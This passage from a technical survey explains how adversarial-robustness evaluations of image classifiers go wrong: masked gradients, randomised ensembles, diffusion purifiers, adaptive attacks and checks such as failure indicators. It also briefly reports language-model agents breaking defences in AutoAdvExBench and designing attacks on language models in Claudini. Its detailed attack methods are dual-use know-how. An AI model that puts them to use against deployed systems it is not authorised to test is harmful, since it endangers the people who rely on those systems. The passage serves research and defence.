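| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | not run |
| One classifier with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
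| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | not run |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

For the single model with a front end, comparing attacks of different order clearly shows that the gradient attack has failed. PGD, with 50 steps and five restarts, lowers accuracy by only 3 points, while Square Attack succeeds on nearly every image. Zeroth-order PGD, which estimates the gradient by finite differences, does almost as well as Square Attack in ten steps.

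The cause is harder to see than in the older defences. The front end is differentiable everywhere that matters, and it has a skip connection, which usually helps gradients pass through a network. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients during an attack on a larger model and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10% to 30% of the gradient entries had an absolute value below 0.01, with or without the front end. However, the front end made the extreme values 10 to 100 times larger.

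Their experiments locate the masking in the front end without settling how it arises, but calculus leaves room for one explanation. A function can be tiny and still have a steep slope. Take a single pixel on a scale of 0 to 1 and let

f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(5000x)

This changes the pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level. Its derivative is 1 + 5cos(5000x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative for about 44% of pixel values. An attacker who follows the exact gradient therefore pushes about 44% of the pixels the wrong way. FGSM then keeps about an eighth of its effect, by the formula given earlier for transferred attacks on a linear model.

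Training probably favours something of this kind. As with one-step attacks, the front end can lower its training loss either by making the model robust or by making PGD fail, and a front end that hardly changes the image can do little to make the model robust.

### Why a random ensemble also stops the query attacks

Choosing a model at random for each query protects the ensembles from Square Attack, even without front ends. Suppose the three models classify an image correctly with margins of 2, 3 and 5, and a new patch would lower each margin by 0.1. Square Attack keeps a patch only if the score beats the best one so far. Once a query has returned the margin of 2, the attack accepts the patch only if the next query reaches the same model, so it rejects two thirds of the useful patches. The final image suits only one of the three models. Finite differences have a similar problem, because a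 true difference of 0.1 is lost when the two evaluations come from models whose margins differ by 1 to 3.

PGD doesn't compare one query with another, so this kind of randomness barely hinders it. Each gradient comes from one of three models that share an architecture, so a step that harms one usually harms the others, and PGD cuts the plain ensemble's accuracy to 2%. The front ends remove this last weakness. With both the randomness and the front ends in place, the ensemble in the table kept 70% accuracy under AutoAttack.

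The protection isn't universal. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three plain ResNet-18 networks had 2% accuracy under Square Attack, the same as a single network, perhaps because the three were too similar.

AutoAttack can handle randomness when nothing masks the gradients. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles of three adversarially trained models with different architectures and no front ends. In one ensemble, the individual models averaged 30% accuracy under PGD. The whole ensemble kept 64% under PGD but 29% under AutoAttack, which averages gradients over 20 draws. Front ends on adversarially trained classifiers can make AutoAttack overestimate robustness even without randomness, as later results show, but the overestimate is much larger when front ends and randomness are combined.

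AutoAttack's standard settings make the problem worse. When AutoAttack detects a randomised model, it prints a warning and suggests a "rand" version, which contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss, and they added Square Attack back for their tests.

### The adapted attack

The adapted attack computes gradients without the front end f. Since f(x) ≈ x, PGD can use the classifier's gradient at x. This is a variant of BPDA, which normally takes the gradient at f(x). A second version uses Auto-PGD to make adversarial examples on the classifier alone, then feeds them to the full model. Ignoring the defence in this way failed against PixelDefend, which changes the image much more.

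Boytsov and colleagues used the second version on models whose classifiers had already been adversarially trained. All attacks in this table have a budget of 8/255.

| Budget in training | Single model, AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Single model, all of AutoAttack | Single model, transferred | Ensemble, AutoAttack | Ensemble, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
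| 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The first row shows the main result. Square Attack cuts the single model's accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0%, which is a clear warning sign, but it lowers the ensemble's accuracy by less than two points beyond the gradient attacks. An evaluator would see the ensemble stay above 90% under both the gradient attacks and Square Attack, and would overestimate its robust accuracy by at least 72 points.

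Adversarial training has made these classifiers somewhat robust, so their accuracy under the adapted attack doesn't fall to zero. It falls nearly to zero when the classifiers have had only ordinary training. Five such ensembles on CIFAR-10 kept 60% to 74% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 1% to 6% under BPDA. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, four ensembles kept 42% to 63% under AutoAttack and 0% under BPDA.

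RobustBench's conditions rule out the random ensembles but apparently not the single models. The single model in the last row has 60.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, not far below the 66.6% of the best CIFAR-10 model listed at the time without extra training data. Transferred examples reduce its accuracy to 43.6%, about what PGD training achieves alone.

### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification revives the idea behind PixelDefend with a much better image generator. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. To purify an input x, the defence first mixes in random noise,

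x′ = √(1 − v) · x + √v · noise

and then runs the model to take it out again. The noise should drown the attacker's small changes, and the model should restore the picture. The noise level v needs some care, since too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content. In the schedule that Lee and Kim (2023) used in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, v is 0.012 after 30 noising steps and 0.606 after 300.

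The best-known version is DiffPure (2022). Its designers knew that an attack has to include the purifier, but an ordinary backward pass must store the intermediate results of every denoising step, and each step runs a large network. They instead used the adjoint method, which saves memory by recomputing those results backwards from the final image. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

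A small example shows how the solver can go wrong. Suppose x shrinks at a rate equal to its own value, and the solver takes two steps of length 0.5. x goes from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. Running the same solver backwards from 0.25 gives 0.375 and then 0.5625. The adjoint method would therefore compute part of the gradient at 0.5625, although the forward pass started at 1.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker computes gradients through a version with few steps, which fits in memory, and uses them to attack the full version. They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Against the randomised purifiers, they ran 200 steps of PGD with gradients averaged over 20 samples. DISCO is a purifier that doesn't use diffusion.

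| Defence | Weaker gradient | Accuracy | Accuracy with direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA was the weaker attack against every defence in the comparison, including DiffPure, which kept 81.45% accuracy under it. BPDA broke many defences in 2018 because simple functions approximated those defences well. The identity function is probably a poor approximation of a process that adds heavy noise to an image and then regenerates it.

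AutoAttack was weaker than plain PGD here too. It left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy and ADP with 59.53%, 17 and 26 points more than PGD with averaged gradients did. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes this to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and the amount of randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites cases in which AutoAttack's "rand" version was weaker than the standard one, even though "rand" is designed for randomised models. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients, computed directly through the whole defence if memory allows and through a surrogate if not.

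Even 46.84% is only an upper bound. *ADBM* (2024) objects that the surrogate doesn't give the full gradient. Another group's attack had computed the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest, but *ADBM* criticises it for using too few steps or random samples.

### One random pass or many

The other source of inflated scores is the way evaluators count successes. Most tests purify each adversarial image once and record whether the classifier gets it right. Kassis and colleagues (2024), in *DiffBreak*, call this invalid, and Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, make a similar complaint. If an image fools the classifier after 30% of purifications, a single pass will usually record it as a failed attack. An attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds with probability

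1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Counting any error in ten tries would understate the defence's robustness, because a randomised model also makes occasional mistakes on clean images. Kassis and colleagues propose a majority vote over several purified copies as a fairer test. With 11 copies, the image in the example would fool the vote only about 8% of the time, while an image that fools 60% of purifications would fool it about 75% of the time. They found that voting also makes the defence somewhat more robust.

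The scoring rule also affects the choice of attack. Averaging gradients over all purifications, as EOT does, can cancel them out. Suppose brightening a pixel helps the attack under half of the purifications and harms it equally under the other half. The average gradient is then zero, so the attack stalls. But an attacker who may resubmit needs to succeed under only one of the halves, so *DiffHammer* concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

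*DiffBreak* goes further and disputes the basic reasoning behind the defence. It presents a proof that a gradient attack on the whole system effectively attacks the diffusion model, which then produces adversarial images instead of cleaning them. Kassis and colleagues therefore attribute the reported robustness to inaccurate gradients and single-pass scoring. They also adapted a method for removing watermarks from deepfakes. The adapted attack makes broad, smooth changes that denoisers tend not to remove, and they report that it defeats the defence even under majority voting.

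*TARO* (2026) ran that low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 and found 0.0% accuracy both for a version of DiffPure and for a purifier that denoises in one step. These results aren't comparable with Lee and Kim's because the attack has a different threat model, which limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure rather than how far any pixel moves. *TARO* also proposes a new purifier and reports that it is substantially more robust to this attack. So far only the purifier's designers have tested it, and results of that kind have often failed to hold up.

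### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan introduced "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that seemed to have better evidence behind it. The defence feeds the classifier several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, takes a prediction from each of several layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Attacks on the model also produced recognisable features of the target class, such as parts of a cat. Robust models often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were sound.

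CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. For each class, it returns the third-highest result. If the results for a class across five layers are 0, −1, −2, −4 and −6, the output is −2. Small changes in the layers with −1, −4 and −6 don't affect this output, so those layers contribute nothing to its gradient, whereas a small change in any layer would change the mean, −2.6.

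In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the models with the released code and attacked 100 test images ten times each, with a budget of 8/255. They added one change to the attack at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
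| The same, on a copy that uses the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaged gradients (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging, more steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Running PGD for longer beat AutoAttack, probably because many steps even out the randomness. The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax. The attackers made their examples on a copy of the defence with CrossMax replaced and tested them on the real one, so this is a transfer attack from a model that differs from its target in one known way. Their Auto-PGD variant used another existing technique, which allows three times the perturbation budget for the first 30% of the run and twice the budget for the next 30%, then shrinks the changes to the permitted size.

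The final figures come from 100 images, so their standard error is about three points, which is small compared with the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10. All the techniques were already in the literature. The perturbations were indeed recognisable, but a model can produce recognisable perturbations without being robust.

The first version of the re-test had a bug, which Fort found. Each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some changes came out ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues corrected their figures and now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate script that tests only the size of the changes and the defended model's answers.

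### How to design an adaptive attack

By 2020, most defence designers were already trying to adapt their attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of these defences had come with an adaptive evaluation. They blame designers' habit of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence, and suspect that attack papers encourage this by showing only the attack that finally worked.

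They therefore describe the whole process, including the guesses. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Read the paper and the code, and write down reasons why the original attack might have failed.
2. Attack the complete defence, or something very close to it, with plain gradient descent and the simplest suitable loss.
3. If that fails, find the one or two components that do most of the work and aim at those.
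4. Check that the loss is consistent, meaning that a higher loss always brings the attack closer to success.
5. Try other ways of optimising the same loss, including gradient-free ones, and repeat with whatever the failures have revealed.

The adapted attacks were usually simpler than the defence designers' own. One defence passed its outputs through log(exp(y)). In exact arithmetic this leaves the outputs unchanged, but it makes the gradients numerically unstable. Removing that operation was enough to break the defence.

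"The Odds are Odd" proposes a detector that shows why an attack's loss matters. The detector adds noise to an input and measures how the logits change. Its score is the sum of two terms, one that is large when noise easily changes the prediction and one that is large when the model is unusually confident. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop at the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction, so the first term is large. PGD goes far past the boundary, where the model is unusually confident, so the second term is large. The paper combined PGD with EOT, which reduces the first term but not the second.

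Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image x_t from another class and searched for a small change that gave the input the same logits z:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

An input with the logits of an ordinary picture looks neither too confident nor too uncertain. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples with one source of noise and 10% with ten. The designers had used EOT, which was the right tool for the randomness, but had applied it to the wrong loss. Adding EOT to this loss brought detection to 0%.

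Weaker attacks overestimated the robustness of k-Winners-Take-All because of their optimiser. This defence keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the predictions jump. Its designers intended to destroy the gradient, and they relied on transfer attacks from a separately trained copy as evidence that the model was robust anyway. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations and took 100 steps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below that of adversarial training without the defence. In the 2020 re-test, AutoAttack had left 18.50% accuracy on a network of this design by Xiao and colleagues.

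### Fixed tests and hand-made attacks

The DeepSec team objected to adaptive attacks because the results depend on the attacker's skill, which makes defences hard to compare. The thirteen defences show a second difficulty, which is that designers know their own defences best, yet nearly all of their adapted attacks were too weak.

This objection matters when an attack fails but has very little force when one succeeds, because anyone can check the saved images against the model and the budget, however much skill it took to find them. Adding those images to a fixed test, and counting the worst result for each original image, can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy.

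One weakness of a fixed test is that researchers learn what it measures. By the end of 2023 the main AutoAttack papers had about 2,500 citations. If many groups test ideas against the same four attacks and publish the ones that score well, some of the published models will merely happen to defeat those attacks, even if nobody cheats. The convolutional front end came from a routine training procedure, and it worked on all three datasets and every architecture that Boytsov and colleagues tried.

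AutoAttack's fixed test seems good enough for ranking networks that differ only in the details of their adversarial training, and it is useful to test them all the same way. When a defence adds a new component, however, the AutoAttack score is at best a starting point, and most of the evidence has to come from attacks on that component.

### Automating the adaptation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Two of them later helped to build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can carry out such attacks. It contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and use tools, receives the defence's code and 1,000 images and must return altered images within the perturbation budget.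 It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its clean accuracy.

Their own agent works through four steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real defences in the March 2025 version, it got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and got FGSM to work on 13 and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Other failures came in adapting the attack. In one case the model replaced an operation that has no derivative with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the model never found the right repair.

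The version published in July 2025 has the newest scores.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Carlini and colleagues stress the gap between the columns. Two models that are almost equal on tidy code differ by more than a factor of two on real research code. The highest possible score on real defences may be below 100%, since some might keep more than half their clean accuracy under any attack. An agent can break some defences with gradient-free search alone, without adapting anything. The scores are more than a year old, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

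More recent work suggests that agents can also improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

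## Checks that tell a failed attack from a robust model

A successful adaptive attack proves that earlier attacks missed adversarial examples, but designing one takes time and skill. Evaluators can often detect a failing attack sooner by checking for results that a working attack could not produce, or by trying the attack on a task with a known answer.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a model's gradients are misleading an attack:

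1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

An iterative attack such as PGD can reach any point that a single-step attack such as FGSM reaches, and it recomputes the gradient along the way. If FGSM succeeds on more images than PGD, then PGD has probably stalled at a small peak in the loss that one large step jumps over. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at every step for a single image. Most steps should move the loss in the attacker's favour, and if they don't, a smaller step size may help.

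The comparison of black-box and white-box attacks relies on the inference from the first section that an attacker with gradients can ignore them. Carlini and colleagues recommend collecting the images that only the black-box attack breaks and checking whether they are related.

With no limit on how much it can change an image, an attack can replace it with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to 0%. Some limits are loose enough to allow nearly the same thing. On CIFAR-10, changes of 0.2 per pixel (on a scale of 0 to 1) make most images unrecognisable. On MNIST, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so claims of robustness beyond that distance are not credible.

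Random sampling is a very weak attack when there are many pixels. In the linear model of the first section, FGSM changes the score by ε·m·n, while a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically changes it by only about ε·m·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, a typical random pattern has about 1/55 of FGSM's effect, and even the best of 100,000 would have only about 8% of it. If random sampling succeeds where PGD fails, PGD must be making almost no progress.

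A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so accuracy under attack should never rise as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to plot accuracy against the budget and extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero. To save time, they suggest a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. But the search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, so it can hide a rise in accuracy that would reveal a failed attack. It is safer to run the attack in full at a few budgets.

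### Ballot classifiers with misleading gradients

The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* show several of these signs, although none had a defence. They classify scanned ballot bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels, as marked or unmarked. The researchers trained one ResNet-20 on ordinary bubbles and artificial borderline marks. The table gives its accuracy on ordinary bubbles under attack. MIM is an iterative gradient attack with momentum.

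| Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.1% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| PGD | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| MIM | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Auto-PGD, margin between logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can turn any empty bubble into a filled one, so accuracy should be 0%. PGD and MIM left accuracy at 16.6%, the same as at 4/255. Auto-PGD was far less effective with large budgets than with the smallest one. The first four attacks all used cross-entropy, whose gradient rounded to zero for many images. A loss based on the logits fixed this problem and reduced accuracy to 0% even at the smallest budget.

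A second ResNet-20, trained without the borderline marks, looked even more suspicious. The iterative attacks with cross-entropy left it at 100% accuracy at every budget, while FGSM reduced it to 0% at 255/255. After the same repair, Auto-PGD still left accuracy at 100% at 8/255 and 99.5% at 16/255, and accuracy reached 0% only at the full range. The original attack was just as broken here, but its results at small budgets were nearly correct. A warning sign therefore shows that the attack is unreliable, and the evaluator has to repair it before drawing any conclusion about the model.

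### A defence that showed none of the signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case of gradient masking. Several later papers used it as a checklist anyway, and argued that a defence with none of the signs did not get its robustness from obfuscated gradients.

One such defence is parametric noise injection (PNI), from 2019. In its standard form, it adds fresh random noise to the network's weights every time the network runs:

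ṽ = v + α · η

Here v is a weight, η is Gaussian noise with the same spread as the layer's weights, and α is a noise level that the network learns during adversarial training.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested PNI on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, using 10-step PGD with five restarts. Accuracy under attack was 50.94% for a ResNet-50 without noise and 60.60% for one with PNI. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, as in expectation over transformation, accuracy with PNI fell to 44.50%. The first attack had made the network with PNI look almost 10 points more robust than the plain one, when it was apparently about 6 points less robust.

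At budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255, all five versions of PNI tested on the ResNet-50 did better than the plain network under ordinary PGD and worse under PGD with averaged gradients. A vision transformer, tested on all 1,000 classes, showed the same reversal with smaller differences.

The fall from 60.60% to 44.50% is strong evidence that the noise was hiding adversarial examples. The evidence that PNI makes a network less robust is a little weaker. If an image counts as broken when any of the five restarts succeeds, a noisy network has five chances to misclassify it by chance, a disadvantage that a network without noise doesn't have.

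PNI could pass the five checks because its noise can weaken all the attacks without changing their usual order. The checks detect a gradient attack that stops working or does worse than a weaker attack. Noise in the weights leaves the gradient roughly right, so PGD still works, though less well. It still reduced accuracy more than FGSM, which left it at 71.24%. Noise also hinders attacks that compare one query with another, so a black-box attack is unlikely to do better than PGD.

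PNI passed all five checks in its original paper even though the defence depended on masked gradients. Popovic and colleagues relied on that result and didn't repeat the checks on their own ImageNet networks, where a warning sign might have appeared. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but say that even this may not cover every case. Passing all five checks is therefore only weak evidence that an evaluation has succeeded, though a warning sign on any of them is good evidence that it has failed.

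### Checking whether the attack has finished

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling an attack's number of iterations and checking whether it fools the model on more images. If it does, the original run was too short. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, they say, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations when each step is one brightness level. They see few realistic threat models in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

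Doubling the iterations would have caught some of the errors in earlier sections, such as the network that looked more robust only because PGD stopped after 5 steps. It can't detect an attack that is stuck at a poor solution. On the staircase classifier, PGD never leaves its starting point, so doubling the iterations doesn't change the result and the attack appears to have fully converged.

Other checks from the same guidelines can catch some of these cases:

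- Start the attack from several random points near the image. Earlier work found at least ten to be effective.
- If the defence is randomised, fix the random choices and attack again. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't what is stopping it, and the attack probably has a fault.
- Remove the parts of the system that are supposed to provide robustness, and attack what is left. If the remaining model still looks robust, some other component is interfering with the attack.
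- Try a new attack on a model that is already known to be weak.

### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, turns checks like these into six measurements that software can make while a gradient attack runs.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty component on the backward pass |
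| Unstable predictions | The loss changes sharply between neighbouring points | Average the gradient |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving near the end | Change the step size or add iterations |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
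| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the software draws 100 points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the image and calculates

V = (1/100) Σᵢ |ℓ₀ − ℓᵢ| / |ℓ₀|

where ℓ₀ is the loss at the image and ℓᵢ is the loss at point i. The indicator triggers if V is at least 10%.

The check for incomplete optimisation records the best loss found so far at each iteration and calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last ten. Suppose the attacker is trying to lower the loss, and its best value falls from 2.0 to 0.5 in 90 iterations and to 0.4 in the next ten. The last ten contributed 0.1 of the total improvement of 1.6, or about 6%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack needs more iterations.

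Silent success is purely a programming error, in which an attack returns the last point of its search even if an earlier point fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

Making the six measurements in the following order saves computation. The evaluator first checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on about ten images, because a fault in either would make a full run useless. After repairing any fault, the evaluator runs the attack on all the images and checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the original attack still fails for no apparent reason, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack last, on about ten images.

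Pintor and colleagues tried this on defences whose original evaluations were mostly known to be wrong. The table shows six of them, each tested on 100 images. For Auto-PGD, it gives the lower of the cross-entropy and DLR results. Deep neural rejection is a detector that treats suspicious inputs as an extra class.

| Defence | Main indicators | Original attack | Auto-PGD | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
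| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Transfer failure | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimisation | 75% | 2% | 3% |

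Auto-PGD was enough for three of the six, because it adjusts its own step size and the DLR loss avoids the vanishing gradients of distillation. It fell well short on JPEG compression, where it could only attack the undefended network and transfer the results. On k-Winners-Take-All, some indicators still triggered after the repairs, which suggests that 9% was also too high. No indicator triggered on either the undefended control network, which had 0% accuracy under PGD, or the adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

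The indicators also need less computation than a black-box attack, because they mostly reuse numbers that the gradient attack already computes. RobustBench has added a flag for models on which the black-box Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks, but Square Attack needs thousands of queries per image and can itself fail.

Results for six further models, which their designers had presented as robust, are harder to interpret. Auto-PGD without a budget failed on some images for all six, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that these evaluations are unreliable. For five of the models, it failed on two to five of the ten images tested. That seems too little to discredit their scores at 8/255, because an unbounded search can get stuck in a flat region far outside the budget, as happened with the ballot classifiers. The sixth model, by Stutz and colleagues, deserves more suspicion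 because the unbounded attack failed on all ten images and the model kept 90% accuracy within the budget.

Pintor and colleagues compare their method with software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has no bugs. Similarly, if no indicator triggers, a stronger attack may still succeed.

### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far rely on signs that an attack is failing. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a direct test. The evaluator alters the model so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget, then checks whether the attack finds one. If it doesn't, its failure on the original model is not evidence that the original model is robust.

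For a network whose last layer is linear, as in most image classifiers, the test has five steps for each image:

1. Draw random points close to the image, and one or more points at exactly the distance ε that the budget allows.
2. Run all of them through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the image and the points close to it and the other for the distant points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
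4. Run the original attack on this new classifier. Each distant point is an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and has the other label.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to see how hard the task was.

The test keeps all the layers that might be interfering with the attack. It also rescales the new last layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones. Without this rescaling, the test could accidentally fix the vanishing gradients that large logits cause in a distilled network, and a bad attack would pass.

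In the staircase classifier, the score, floor(10x)/10, stands in for the earlier layers. Around the input 0.45, points between 0.41 and 0.49 all have a score of 0.4. With a budget of 0.1, the evaluator can plant an adversarial example at 0.55, where the score is 0.5, and the new last layer separates the two groups with a threshold of 0.45. FGSM still has a zero gradient, so it returns 0.45 and fails the test. The narrow finite difference fails too. In the first section, these two attacks gave the same robust accuracy, which was far too high. The test shows that both miss an adversarial example known to exist, but it doesn't measure the model's true robust accuracy.

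The task in this example is easy, since a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time. Failure is therefore strong evidence against the attack, but success would prove little, which is why the last step of the test matters.

A successful attack on a model with a detector has to fool both the classifier and the detector, so the test needs two versions, and an adequate attack has to pass both. In the regular version, the evaluator plants only examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, since a detector built for the original task may rarely reject anything in the new one. In the inverted version, the evaluator plants examples that the detector *rejects*, and the attack has to find one of them.

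Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the other two and broke both defences with stronger attacks. The attacks that broke the defences passed the test, so the test isn't simply too hard to pass.

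The test missed the other two of the thirteen, even though their evaluations were also weak, possibly because a planted example can be easier to find than a real one. The new last layer has only two classes, and the evaluator chose it to respond to a particular change. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting an evaluation. Failing shows a flaw in the evaluation, but the defence may still be robust. Some designs also need their own version of the test, which may be hard to build for classifiers based on generative models.

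### Testing attacks against each other

AttackBench, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues released in 2024, ranks attacks instead of defences. It compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack gets the same maximum number of forward and backward passes, and its score depends on how close it comes to the smallest change that fools the model. Only a few attacks did better than the rest, and coding errors prevented many from finding better solutions or from running at all. An evaluator should therefore say which library an attack came from, because attacks with the same name can differ in strength. The true smallest change is unknown for most images, so the benchmark uses the best result from all the attacks instead, and an attack loses no points for missing a smaller change that every other attack also missed.

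Another approach is to examine the whole path that PGD takes instead of only its result. In 2026, Durgule trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. For each network, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images and recorded the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the step at which the prediction first became wrong. Networks trained with different budgets had substantially different robust accuracies, but their average loss curves and gradient similarities looked much alike. The number of steps before failure distinguished the networks better.

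A smooth loss curve is thus poor evidence of robustness, although an erratic one can still be a sign of a fault. Steps to failure are more informative, but they add less to the usual score than they seem to, because the share of images that fail by step 5 is almost the same as the error rate under 5-step PGD. A network with masked gradients would look excellent by this measure too, since its failures would come late or never. The study also covers only one small architecture, so the pattern may not hold for larger networks.

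### A layered evaluation, step by step

These checks work best in order, starting with those that need the least compute. Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist blindly, so this sequence is a starting point. The example is an invented CIFAR-10 model in which a small trained denoiser processes each image before it reaches an adversarially trained classifier. The attacks use a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 1,000 test images.

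1. State the threat model and measure clean accuracy.
2. Try 10,000 or more random changes to each image.
3. Run FGSM and then PGD through the complete defence, with several random starts. Double the number of PGD iterations.
4. Repeat PGD at several budgets, including one with no limit.
5. Transfer adversarial examples from the most similar undefended model.
6. Run a gradient-free attack that uses scores, such as Square Attack, and one that uses only labels, such as the Boundary Attack.
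7. Check the failure indicators and plant adversarial examples for the gradient attack to find.
8. Design an attack for whatever the earlier steps have exposed, then put that attack through the same checks.

The table shows the invented results, leaving out the Boundary Attack for brevity. "Worst case so far" counts an image as correct only if the model has classified it correctly in every test up to that row.

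| Test | Accuracy in this test | Worst case so far | Newly broken images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 86.0% | – |
| Random noise | 85.1% | 85.1% | 9 |
| FGSM | 80.2% | 80.0% | 51 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 74.5% | 74.3% | 57 |
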